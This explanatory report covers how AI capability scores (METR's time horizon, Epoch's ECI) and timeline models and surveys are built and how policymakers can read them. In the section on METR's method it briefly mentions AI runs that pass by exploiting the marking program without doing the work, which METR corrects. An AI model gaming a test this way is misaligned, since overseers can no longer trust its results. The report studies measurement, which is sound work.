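# How numerical forecasts and scores of AI progress shape policy judgement

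## What numbers are used to describe AI progress?

Researchers, forecasters and AI companies describe AI progress largely in numbers: test scores, dates for milestones, probabilities of harm, and thresholds that require someone to act. An official might tell a minister that AI will automate AI research in 2027. The year may come from a computer model, a survey of experts or a written scenario, and the official may have stated as fact what the forecaster offered as one possibility among many. "Automate AI research" is also ambiguous. It could mean that software does the coding, or that it does nearly everything a research laboratory does, and forecasters give different dates for the two.

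### Four kinds of number

A capability score rates an existing AI system. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). It set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5. Because these values were arbitrary, a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores, and Epoch AI intends a ten-point difference to represent the same gain anywhere on the scale. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two and four other models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. A model can top the index and still fall short of that standard because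 the index compares models only with one another, not with the demands of a job.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Some forecasters compute theirs with a timeline model, a set of equations and assumed inputs. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published one such model by Thomas Kwa in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The model's eight inputs include the share of AI research and development that AI had already automated in January 2026 and how quickly that share rises as AI systems improve. Kwa's central forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of this work in 2032. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, maintains a larger model, with 33 inputs by Kwa's count. It forecasts a different milestone, called the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading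 AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could reach that milestone while people still chose which experiments to run.

Other dates come from asking people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, uses the most recent large survey of AI experts available to it in early 2026, with answers from 2023. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The dates are 69 years apart because the survey defined the two milestones differently. Full automation requires employers to actually put the machines to work, whereas high-level machine intelligence requires only that the machines be able to do the work. Sarma and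 colleagues put the effect of different wording at ten to fifteen years, even when the definition stays the same. Surveys also collect probabilities for events without dates, such as the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

Unlike these other numbers, a threshold is a value that people choose in advance, and passing it commits them to act, or at least to think again. Sarma and colleagues give two examples: planners who had assumed a long wait should revise that assumption if AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. AI companies have also adopted thresholds through "if-then" commitments, in which they promise to apply given safeguards if a model shows a given dangerous ability. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published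 or updated safety frameworks for their most advanced models during 2025.

### Medians, intervals and distributions over dates

Forecasters who take uncertainty seriously give a probability for each year instead of naming a single year. Together, these probabilities form a probability distribution over dates. The table below shows an invented distribution for an AI milestone, as a forecaster might state it at the end of 2026.

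| Period | Chance that the milestone arrives in it | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2028 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 13% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
| 2030 | 14% | 54% |
| 2031 to 2034 | 20% | 74% |
| 2035 to 2044 | 14% | 88% |
| 2045 or later, or never | 12% | 100% |

The median is the date at which the running total of probability reaches 50%, so the milestone is as likely to come before it as after it. In this table the median falls in 2030, but the forecaster gives only a 14% chance that the milestone arrives that year. There is a 40% chance that it comes earlier and a 46% chance that it comes later or not at all. An official who shortens "median 2030" to "it will happen in 2030" therefore presents as certain an event that the forecaster thinks unlikely. The median also need not be the most likely single year, or mode, which in this table is 2029.

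The difference between median and mode partly answers the minister. The year 2027 is familiar from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timing was initially close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by co-author Scott Alexander, explains that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the most likely year. Lifland also said that a detailed story is useful because it commits its writers to specific hypotheses, but that each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The briefing's figure was therefore one forecaster's most likely year, attached to a scenario that its writers did not expect to unfold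 exactly as told.

Most distributions over AI dates have a long tail of late dates, as the invented one does, because the milestone cannot arrive in the past but can be delayed for decades. The AI Futures Project gave another reason for the tail in a reply to a reader. It expects computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly in later years, so a milestone that the industry misses during the current period of rapid growth could take much longer to reach afterwards. The tail is also a good reason to report medians, because calculating an average would require a date even for the possibility that the milestone never arrives.

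In August 2026, one member of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that the Automated Coder would exist by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. A minister who heard only the median, which falls before 2030, would not know that the forecast also implies a 20% chance that nobody will have built such a system by 2035.

The uncertainty in a score is usually expressed as a confidence interval. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 an ECI of 147, with a 90% confidence interval from 145 to 149. If the method behind this interval were repeated many times with fresh data, about 90% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. The March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores just under 145, with an interval from 143 to 147. The two intervals overlap, which is a reason for caution about which model ranks higher. Forecasters also use ranges to express their uncertainty about dates,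 and these are simpler to interpret. An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. In the invented table, that interval starts before 2028 and ends after 2045.

### Doubt about the inputs and doubt about the model

Suppose a town wants to know how long its reservoir will last in a drought. The reservoir holds 9,000 million litres, and the engineer believes the town draws between 50 and 60 million litres a day, so she estimates that the water will last between 150 and 180 days. That range reflects parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values that go into a model. A better meter would narrow the range.

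The engineer has also assumed that people use water at the same rate until the last day. If the town introduces rationing once the reservoir is half empty, and rationing halves consumption, the water lasts between 225 and 270 days. That is much longer than any estimate in the first range, and no meter would have revealed the mistake. Doubt about whether a model has the right form is called structural uncertainty. It is harder to handle because repeating the engineer's calculation with different rates of use never reveals it.

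Timeline models have both kinds of uncertainty. Kwa did not know what share of AI research and development AI automated in January 2026, so he let it vary between a quarter and a half, and he gave most of the other inputs similar ranges. The computer then draws values from the ranges, calculates a date, and repeats this many times. The spread of the dates shows the parameter uncertainty, to the extent that the ranges are sensible; Kwa describes them as basically educated guesses. People who share a model can also disagree about its inputs. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Both worked with the project's model but gave it different estimates, for example of how quickly the length of task that AI can complete is doubling (every 4 months for Kokotajlo, every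 4.5 for Lifland).

Structural uncertainty comes from the choice of equations. In Kwa's model, AI approaches full automation of research but never reaches it, while in the AI Futures Project's model, AI does all of the coding once it reaches a certain level of ability. Neither form is absurd, and data from 2026 can hardly decide between them because they differ most at levels of automation that no company has reached.

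The two kinds of doubt are not always easy to separate. One input to the AI Futures Project's model determines whether the time horizon (the length of task that an AI can complete at a stated success rate) doubles at a steady pace or faster each time. It is only one of 33 values, but it determines the shape of the curve, and Kwa found that it could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

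A model cannot measure its own structural uncertainty, so forecasters compare results from different methods and adjust them by judgement. The AI Futures Project now estimates the date of the Automated Coder in three ways, by extrapolating the time horizon, the speed-up that programmers get from AI, or the revenue of the leading AI company. All three gave similar dates in August 2026, which the group took as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between three separate models, because all three methods feed the same underlying model and the same people chose the inputs. The project's model gave one member a 70% chance by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. That forecaster thought this too confident, partly because the model leaves out unknown factors, and lowered the figures to 60% and 80% by judgement, since there is no formula for the size of such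 a correction.

### What a policymaker can do with a number

A minister can use a figure about AI to notice a problem, rank it against others, decide when to introduce a policy, or set a rule. The figure must meet very different standards for each use.

Noticing a change is the least demanding use of these numbers. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A minister can see that something sped up without knowing what a point represents. The same is true of the expert survey, in which the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer between two rounds a year apart. The direction of such shifts is enough to notice a change, and Sarma and colleagues regard it as robust, though they consider the exact dates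 highly sensitive to definitions and method.

A minister ranking problems needs some idea of how likely each one is and how bad it would be, because likelihood alone can mislead. Defence ministries, for example, prepare for wars they think improbable. Sarma and colleagues make this comparison and conclude that planners should give attention to AI scenarios that are plausible, serious and poorly prepared for, without waiting for agreement on the odds. A rough probability is enough for this purpose, because if a minister would put the risk near the top of the list at either 5% or 20%, the ranking is the same whichever is right.

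Decisions about timing need more detail from a forecast, because they depend on the distribution and hardly at all on the median. If a new inspectorate takes three years to build and the government begins in January 2027, it opens in January 2030. Someone who knows only that the median for the milestone is 2030 might think this just about soon enough. Under the invented distribution above, there is a 40% chance that the milestone comes first. Whether 40% is tolerable depends on how much harm the delay would do and on what an inspectorate built in haste would get wrong. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", because a government may entrench measures that do not work if it acts too early, or leave society exposed if it waits for conclusive data. Some measures avoid this dilemma. Sarma and colleagues think that jobs policy can respond to changes officials observe in the labour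 market, in which case the forecast matters less.

Policymakers who use a forecast to time a policy should also know what the forecast assumes about policy. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has made its forecast dates conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its distribution is therefore a poor guide to what would happen after a minister imposed a slowdown. The minister would need a second forecast, conditional on the slowdown. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters supply both kinds of forecast.

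Rules require the most precise figures, because an official has to decide whether a particular system is over a line on a particular day, and the company may prefer the other answer. Sarma and colleagues' trigger is 50% automation of AI research, but Kwa, with access to much of the available evidence, could only place a closely related quantity between 25% and 50% at the start of 2026. That uncertainty does little harm in a model, which can be run with every value in the range, but an inspector has to settle on one. A government that wanted to write the trigger into law would therefore first have to specify what counts as automated, who measures it and how large an error it will accept.

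## How is a capability score made?

The two capability scores policymakers are most likely to see are METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Both start from a record of which AI models passed which tests. METR converts that record into hours of human work, which makes its score easy to picture but also easy to misread. Epoch AI uses no such unit so that it can combine many more tests.

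### Timing people, then testing AI

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon. METR had observed that AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps, seemed to fail mostly because they could not string long sequences of actions together. Lacking the skill for any one step seemed to be a less common cause. If so, the length of a task should predict whether an AI completes it, and METR found that the time human experts needed was a strong predictor.

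METR's suite, as it stood for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one slow worker affects less than an ordinary average. If three engineers finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. For 29% of tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a re-analysis by two Berkeley statisticians (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

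The AI then attempts each task six times. METR checks for runs in which the AI passed by exploiting the marking program without doing the work, and human reviewers correct those marks. The process takes at least one to two weeks for each AI, according to METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the AI's probability of success, the curve is:

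ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success, measured in logits. It equals zero when success and failure are equally likely, which happens when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* is the number of logits by which the log-odds fall when the human time *t* doubles.

The following figures describe an imaginary AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 logits per doubling.

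| Human time for the task | Log-odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 60 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 2 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 4 hours | −1.2 | 23% |
| 8 hours | −1.8 | 14% |

An 80% chance of success means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. At 0.6 logits per doubling, the 80% horizon is therefore 2.3 doublings shorter than an hour, which is about 12 minutes. The same calculation gives a 99% horizon of 18 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, partly because doing so would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could then distort the result.

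The choice of curve also affects the score. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles and compared it with an alternative in which the chance of success decays exponentially as human time grows. An AI would follow that curve if it ran the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of work. The two curves ranked the AI models in much the same way and gave horizons of similar size, but they can still differ away from the 50% point. For the imaginary AI with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, an exponential curve would give an 80% horizon of 19 minutes instead of 12.

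### What the hours refer to

People often misinterpret METR's chart because its measures are complex, according to a November 2026 MIT Technology Review article summarized in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, but it is commonly mistaken for the time an AI can work unattended. When AI agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people.

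An AI can pass some tasks consistently and fail others of similar length consistently, so it is also a mistake to assume that it has an even chance on every task at its horizon. In METR's example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third on every run, failed about a third on every run, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole data set. If each run were an independent draw with the probability given by the fitted curve, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all passes or all failures, but the real share was 83%. A user whose AI has failed at a job therefore has less reason to try again than a 50% success rate suggests.

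The human in the comparison is also a newcomer. METR designs its tasks to need no background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time, so METR thinks its times probably overstate how long a professional would take to do equivalent work in their usual job.

METR also averages only the successful human attempts, which creates a bias in the opposite direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

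The doubling time, which is how long the horizon takes to double across successive generations of AI, moved by less than 10% in every variation. This is expected if an error affects all tasks equally. If every human time were a third too low, correcting them would raise every AI's horizon by half, and the trend would shift upwards without becoming steeper. An error that grew with task length would be more serious because it could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. Subject to that doubt, the rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any particular AI.

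### Uncertainty near the ceiling

METR needs tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. If an AI passes most of the longest tasks, METR has little evidence of where it would begin to fail. This happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because METR ran out of longer tasks.

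Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and METR had often guessed the human time for long tasks instead of measuring it. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. That count is cruder than a horizon, but it doesn't rely on extending a curve beyond the data.

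In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The additional long tasks narrowed the uncertainty intervals for recent AI models, but by May METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which analyses METR's data, points out that the old and new versions share 155 tasks, so agreement between them is weaker support than it may look.

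When a score depends on only a few tasks, their subject can strongly affect it. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) found that the earlier suite had only six samples between two and four hours for one AI, most of them from cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its AI's horizon by training it on such contests, without making it better at other software work. This does not show that any company did so.

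Longer tasks would raise the highest score the test can measure, but Cotra wonders whether length still means the same thing once a task takes weeks. Debugging one failing test is hard to divide among several people because each step depends on the last. A project of several months can usually be divided, and may amount to a bundle of shorter tasks. METR's rules exclude the clearest cases by counting a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Most large software projects fall in between. If they can be divided cleanly, an AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on a project of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might itself be a two-month task.

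### Equal multiples are not equal steps

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so going from 3 minutes to 30 covers the same distance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Readers naturally see the two jumps as equal advances. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

Nguyen and Fithian used item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. METR assumes in its formula that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the time it takes a human doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data. They found that difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than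 one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both increases are tenfold.

A more flexible curve will always fit existing data at least as well, so the paper also tested its curve on tasks left out of the fitting. It did better on average on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy. Most of the gain came from AI models of roughly the GPT-4 era, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The old and new methods gave nearly the same horizons for the strongest AI models, so the correction changes the chart's earlier points more than its latest ones.

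The exponential trend holds up in the re-analysis, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute it. Neither method uses release dates to calculate a horizon, so the trend is observed rather than built into the formula. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI's ability without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's line may therefore be a good record of ability on its task suite even where the conversion into human time is wrong.

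### A score with no natural unit

The ECI also uses item-response theory, but it has no equivalent of human time. It has to compare AI models that have taken different tests. Suppose AI model X scores 50% on an easy benchmark and Z scores 50% on a hard one, while a third AI model, Y, takes both and scores 80% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. Y is then 1.39 logits ahead of X on the easy benchmark, and Z is 1.39 logits ahead of Y on the hard one. If both benchmarks separate strong from weak AI models equally sharply, Y is halfway between X and Z in ability. With many AI models and benchmarks, a computer estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best reproduce all the scores.

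The calculation gives the relative distances between AI models but doesn't set a zero or a unit. If X is assigned 130 points and Z 150, as Epoch AI's two reference models are, then Y, midway between them, scores 140. With the same evidence, Y would score 0.5 if X were assigned 0 and Z 1. Nguyen and Fithian describe the lack of an outside reference point as a tradeoff, because the index can include many benchmarks but its numbers are harder to interpret.

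Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*. A degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer, and Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units in this sense. In the invented case, the two 1.39-logit gaps are equal changes in the odds of passing those tests, but whether they are equal amounts of capability cannot be determined from the test results. A scale that stretched the upper half and compressed the lower half would keep every AI model in the same order and, with a suitably altered curve, predict the same scores.

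This complicates the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Fourteen points a year is faster than six only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as one lower down. If other measures showed a similar change, the speed-up would be less likely to be a product of how the scale was built. Epoch AI found acceleration in three measures, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and AI companies have focused much of their training. It warns that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

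That warning concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The ECI's benchmarks may together represent general ability, or mainly the abilities that are easy to test. The time horizon also depends on whether the time a task takes humans predicts how difficult it is for AI. Human time does predict this on METR's software tasks, apart from the flat stretch. But METR found only a weak connection when it tried the method on tasks that involve understanding video, and Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Nguyen and Fithian leave open whether METR's tasks represent real work, but assume for their analysis that the tasks do.

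### Longer tasks, and tasks that need judgement

METR responded to both the ceiling and the narrow range of tasks in an update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and the trend continued. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Nguyen and Fithian had cautioned a month earlier that the relationship between human time and difficulty might change on longer tasks. Reaching a week on the new suite may therefore be a larger or smaller advance than the old scale would suggest.

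The update also included tasks that no program can mark. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests for AI, and METR's researchers judged the results. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of them useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two findings are consistent if a design can reach METR's bar without being good enough for METR to use. In another exercise, AI models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

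This kind of judgement matters for forecasts of automated AI research because such research involves choosing which experiments to run. Judgement is also harder to train. AI companies improve coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful attempts, but this method works poorly when success is vague or takes months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new exercises and was not surprised by the results. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

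### Comparison with work inside the companies

A day after METR's update, the writer Ramez Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the chart misleads even about research and coding inside AI companies. He compared it with new data from OpenAI and Google on how well their models do work their own staff give them. METR had no direct measurement for the comparison, so Naam estimated METR-style horizons from ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

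Naam also gives larger ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, by comparing the companies' data with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the leading AI models on 1 September 2026. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. They are less informative than the matched ratios because they can compare one company's internal results with a better AI model from another company. The 26.7-hour estimate is also well above 16 hours, the point beyond which METR considered its suite unreliable.

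Naam replies to three objections in an addendum, one of which is that the ECI may not be the ideal measure for the comparison. This objection has some merit, because the estimate is affected by errors in two scores and in the conversion between them. But errors of the size that ErnestScribbler found would not eliminate the gap, since dividing 33 by 2.3 still leaves a factor of about 14.

Another objection is that Anthropic, which has not released comparable data, may be far ahead. That could partly explain the larger ratios, but not the ratios of 33 and 41, which come from like-for-like comparisons.

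The objection about impossible tasks is more damaging. Employees sometimes give an AI a job that it cannot finish, for example because it lacks access to a file, and these failures sharply lower an 80% horizon. If 10% of the tasks at every length were impossible for the imaginary AI in the table, it would have to pass 89% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 12 minutes to about 5. If 15% were impossible, the horizon would fall to about 2.5 minutes, and above 20% there would be no 80% horizon. The 50% horizon falls proportionally less, from 60 minutes to 46 when 10% of tasks are impossible. Comparing horizons at 50% success would therefore help show how much of Naam's gap comes from impossible tasks. Even so, an employer who wants to know how often delegated work gets done has good reason to count these failures.

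The two measures may not be comparable. METR's tasks are self-contained and a program marks them, while work inside a company depends on earlier conversations and on colleagues' opinions of the result. METR reports that AI performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. A gap of 33 or 41 times is within that range. Naam's figures are strong evidence against reading the chart as a measure of ordinary office work, but METR had already warned against doing so.

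Naam's claim about growth is a greater challenge to the chart, because a constant gap would only delay when each ability arrives in real work. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict, so the gap is widening. If that continues, the chart's doubling time won't apply to work inside the companies, and forecasts that use it there will give dates that are too early. But four months at one company is a short record, and METR found similar exponential trends on other kinds of task. OpenAI agrees that its AI models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite, but people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

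### What the score allows a reader to say

If a briefing states that AI can now do a week's work, and the underlying figure is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, an accurate version would be "On software tasks that a program can mark, the best AI models succeed about half the time at jobs that would take a skilled newcomer a working week." The official should add the confidence interval and check how many tasks of that length the AI attempted. If the work requires reliability, the 80% horizon is better to quote, and it may be several times shorter.

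From the trend, a reader can say that "the length of software task that AI can complete has been doubling every few months", but not that "AI is twice as capable as it was in the summer", because a doubling in task length doesn't correspond to a fixed increase in capability. From the ECI, a reader can say that one AI model outperforms another across a broad set of benchmarks, if the difference is large compared with the uncertainty.

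Neither score shows whether AI can do a particular organisation's work. The Project Euler paper describes its horizons as summaries specific to one benchmark, which depend on the people and tasks chosen for comparison, and the same caution applies to METR's. A ministry that wants to know whether AI can draft its briefings would learn more by having it draft a few dozen and asking the officials who use them to judge the results.

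## How does a timeline model produce a date?

To turn a time horizon into a date, a forecaster has to decide what horizon AI would need to do the whole job. Tests of today's AI models cannot determine this target. The date then depends on how many doublings separate the current horizon from the target and how long each doubling takes.

### Counting doublings

Suppose AI could take over coding once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, so the horizon would have to grow about 167-fold, or 7.4 doublings (log₂ 167). That would take about 30 months if the horizon doubled every four months, and about 52 months if it doubled every seven.

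| Target horizon | Doublings from 12 hours | Wait at 4 months each | Wait at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 3.8 | 15 months | 27 months |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 7.4 | 30 months | 52 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten working years) | 10.7 | 43 months | 75 months |

Large errors in the target change the date surprisingly little. Raising the target tenfold, from one working year to ten, adds only 3.3 doublings. Errors in the starting value also have a small effect. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 spans a twelvefold range, yet at four months per doubling its two ends give dates only 15 months apart. An error in the doubling time matters more because it affects every doubling, so using seven months instead of four makes the wait for any target 75% longer. METR's data offer some support for both speeds. The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019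 and 2025, but about every three and a half months from 2024 onwards, so a forecaster has to judge which period is the better guide.

### When each doubling is quicker than the last

The table assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time. Some forecasters expect superexponential growth instead, because an AI that can manage a one-month project may need few new skills to manage a two-month one.

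Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for all the doublings, however many there are, is:

4 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) months

If *S* is the sum in brackets, then 0.9*S* is the same series without its first term, so *S* − 0.9*S* = 1 and *S* = 10. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 40 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

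On this curve, AI reaches any target within 40 months, whether a working year or a million years. Going from 12 hours to 2,000 takes 22 months instead of the 30 it takes under exponential growth, and going to 20,000 takes 27 instead of 43. The starting point also matters much less. An AI that started at 12 seconds would reach 2,000 hours in 35 months on this curve, compared with 77 under exponential growth.

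The limit, however, depends heavily on the 10% figure. It equals the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so a 5% reduction gives a limit of 80 months and a 15% reduction gives 27.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published with the *AI 2027* scenario, gave this kind of curve nearly half the weight. It estimated when the leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", and included separate estimates from professional forecasters at FutureSearch. With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of this AI for each of its human research engineers, and each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them. The forecast assumed no major catastrophe or supply disruption, and no slowdown by governments or companies.

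Their first method extends the 80% time horizon instead of the more familiar 50% one. The table gives each forecaster's central estimate, with an 80% range in brackets. Horizons are in working time.

| Input | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon in March 2025 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Horizon needed | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| First doubling time | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
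| Chance that growth is exponential | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time | 45% | 40% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time | 10% | 10% |
| Time to become cheap and fast enough | 4 months (0.5 to 30) | 4 months (0.5 to 30) |
| Lead of companies' unreleased models | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) | 1.2 months (0.25 to 6) |

Lifland thought a superhuman coder would have to handle projects that take the best engineers six months. He raised the figure to ten years on METR's scale because METR's tasks leave out difficulties of real work, such as poor feedback, and because METR timed people who were new to the material. Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers had a horizon of about 90 minutes, so AI might overtake people at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached years.

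Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets differ about 80-fold, or by 6.3 doublings. With a steady doubling time of 4.5 months, Lifland's target takes 73 months to reach and Jurkovic's takes 45. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 37 and 29 months. The superexponential curve reduces the gap between them from more than two years to about eight months.

The model then allows for AI speeding up AI research. It measures the progress still needed in "2024-months", each equal to the field's average monthly progress in 2024, and moves forward one day at a time. As AI improves, more progress happens each day. Lifland's central estimate was that algorithmic progress would be 8.5 times as fast with a superhuman coder. He treated algorithms as half of AI progress and computing power, which the speed-up doesn't affect, as the other half.

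The speed-up roughly halves the wait in both growth cases. Without it, Lifland's central inputs give a date in mid-2031 under exponential growth and mid-2028 under superexponential growth. With it, the model gives September 2028 and January 2027, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Even the branch labelled "exponential" therefore speeds up over time.

Repeating this calculation with inputs drawn at random from their ranges gave Lifland a median of August 2027, with an 80% range from October 2025 to 2039.

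### Adding up the gaps

Lifland gave more weight to a second method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks from METR. The forecasters listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

| Gap | Lifland (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
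|---|---|---|
| Doing tasks that take people a month | 18 | 12.7 |
| Working in large codebases | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made feedback | 6 | 18.3 |
| Handling several linked projects | 1.4 | 2 |
| Learning a company's specialised work | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 6.9 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 14.7 |

These central estimates add up to about 43 months for Lifland and 75 for FutureSearch. The simulated totals tend to be longer because the ranges extend further above the central estimates than below them. After accounting for AI speeding up research, the method gave median dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. FutureSearch's date is later because it used different inputs in the same framework.

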